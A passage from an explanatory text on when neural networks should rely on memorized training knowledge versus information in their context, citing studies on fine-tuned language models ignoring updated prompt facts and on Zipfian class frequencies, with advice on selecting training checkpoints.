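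Stored answers are the better choice if the system will only be used on the classes it trained on and their labels will not change. They also work when the user supplies no examples, and they are safer when the examples may be wrong. Turnbull and Simon point out that a model given false information in its context should ideally rely on what it has memorized. In these cases the engineer can keep training as long as accuracy on new inputs from the known tasks improves.

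The loss is unacceptable if the support set may contain newer or more specific information than the training data. Bryan Chan and colleagues showed how this can fail with Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on eight questions about where people live, including one with the answer that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. When they then stated in the prompt that Kaitlyn lives in an invented city and asked the question again, the original model gave the invented city, but the fine-tuned one answered Kingston. The fine-tuned model still followed the prompt for several of the other people, so a test on one or two names could have missed the problem. A customer-service system with the same failure would use an old address after the customer had given a new one.

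Some systems need both to remember known classes and to learn new ones from context. Stephanie Chan and colleagues found that a network could do both if the characters' frequencies were roughly proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It memorized the ten most common characters and learned new ones from context, but it never memorized the rare ones. The later experiments suggest that this balance is also temporary. An engineer who needs both abilities should therefore set a minimum score for each test before training starts and choose a checkpoint that meets both. If none does, the engineer can keep two checkpoints and use the later one only for inputs that belong to known classes.
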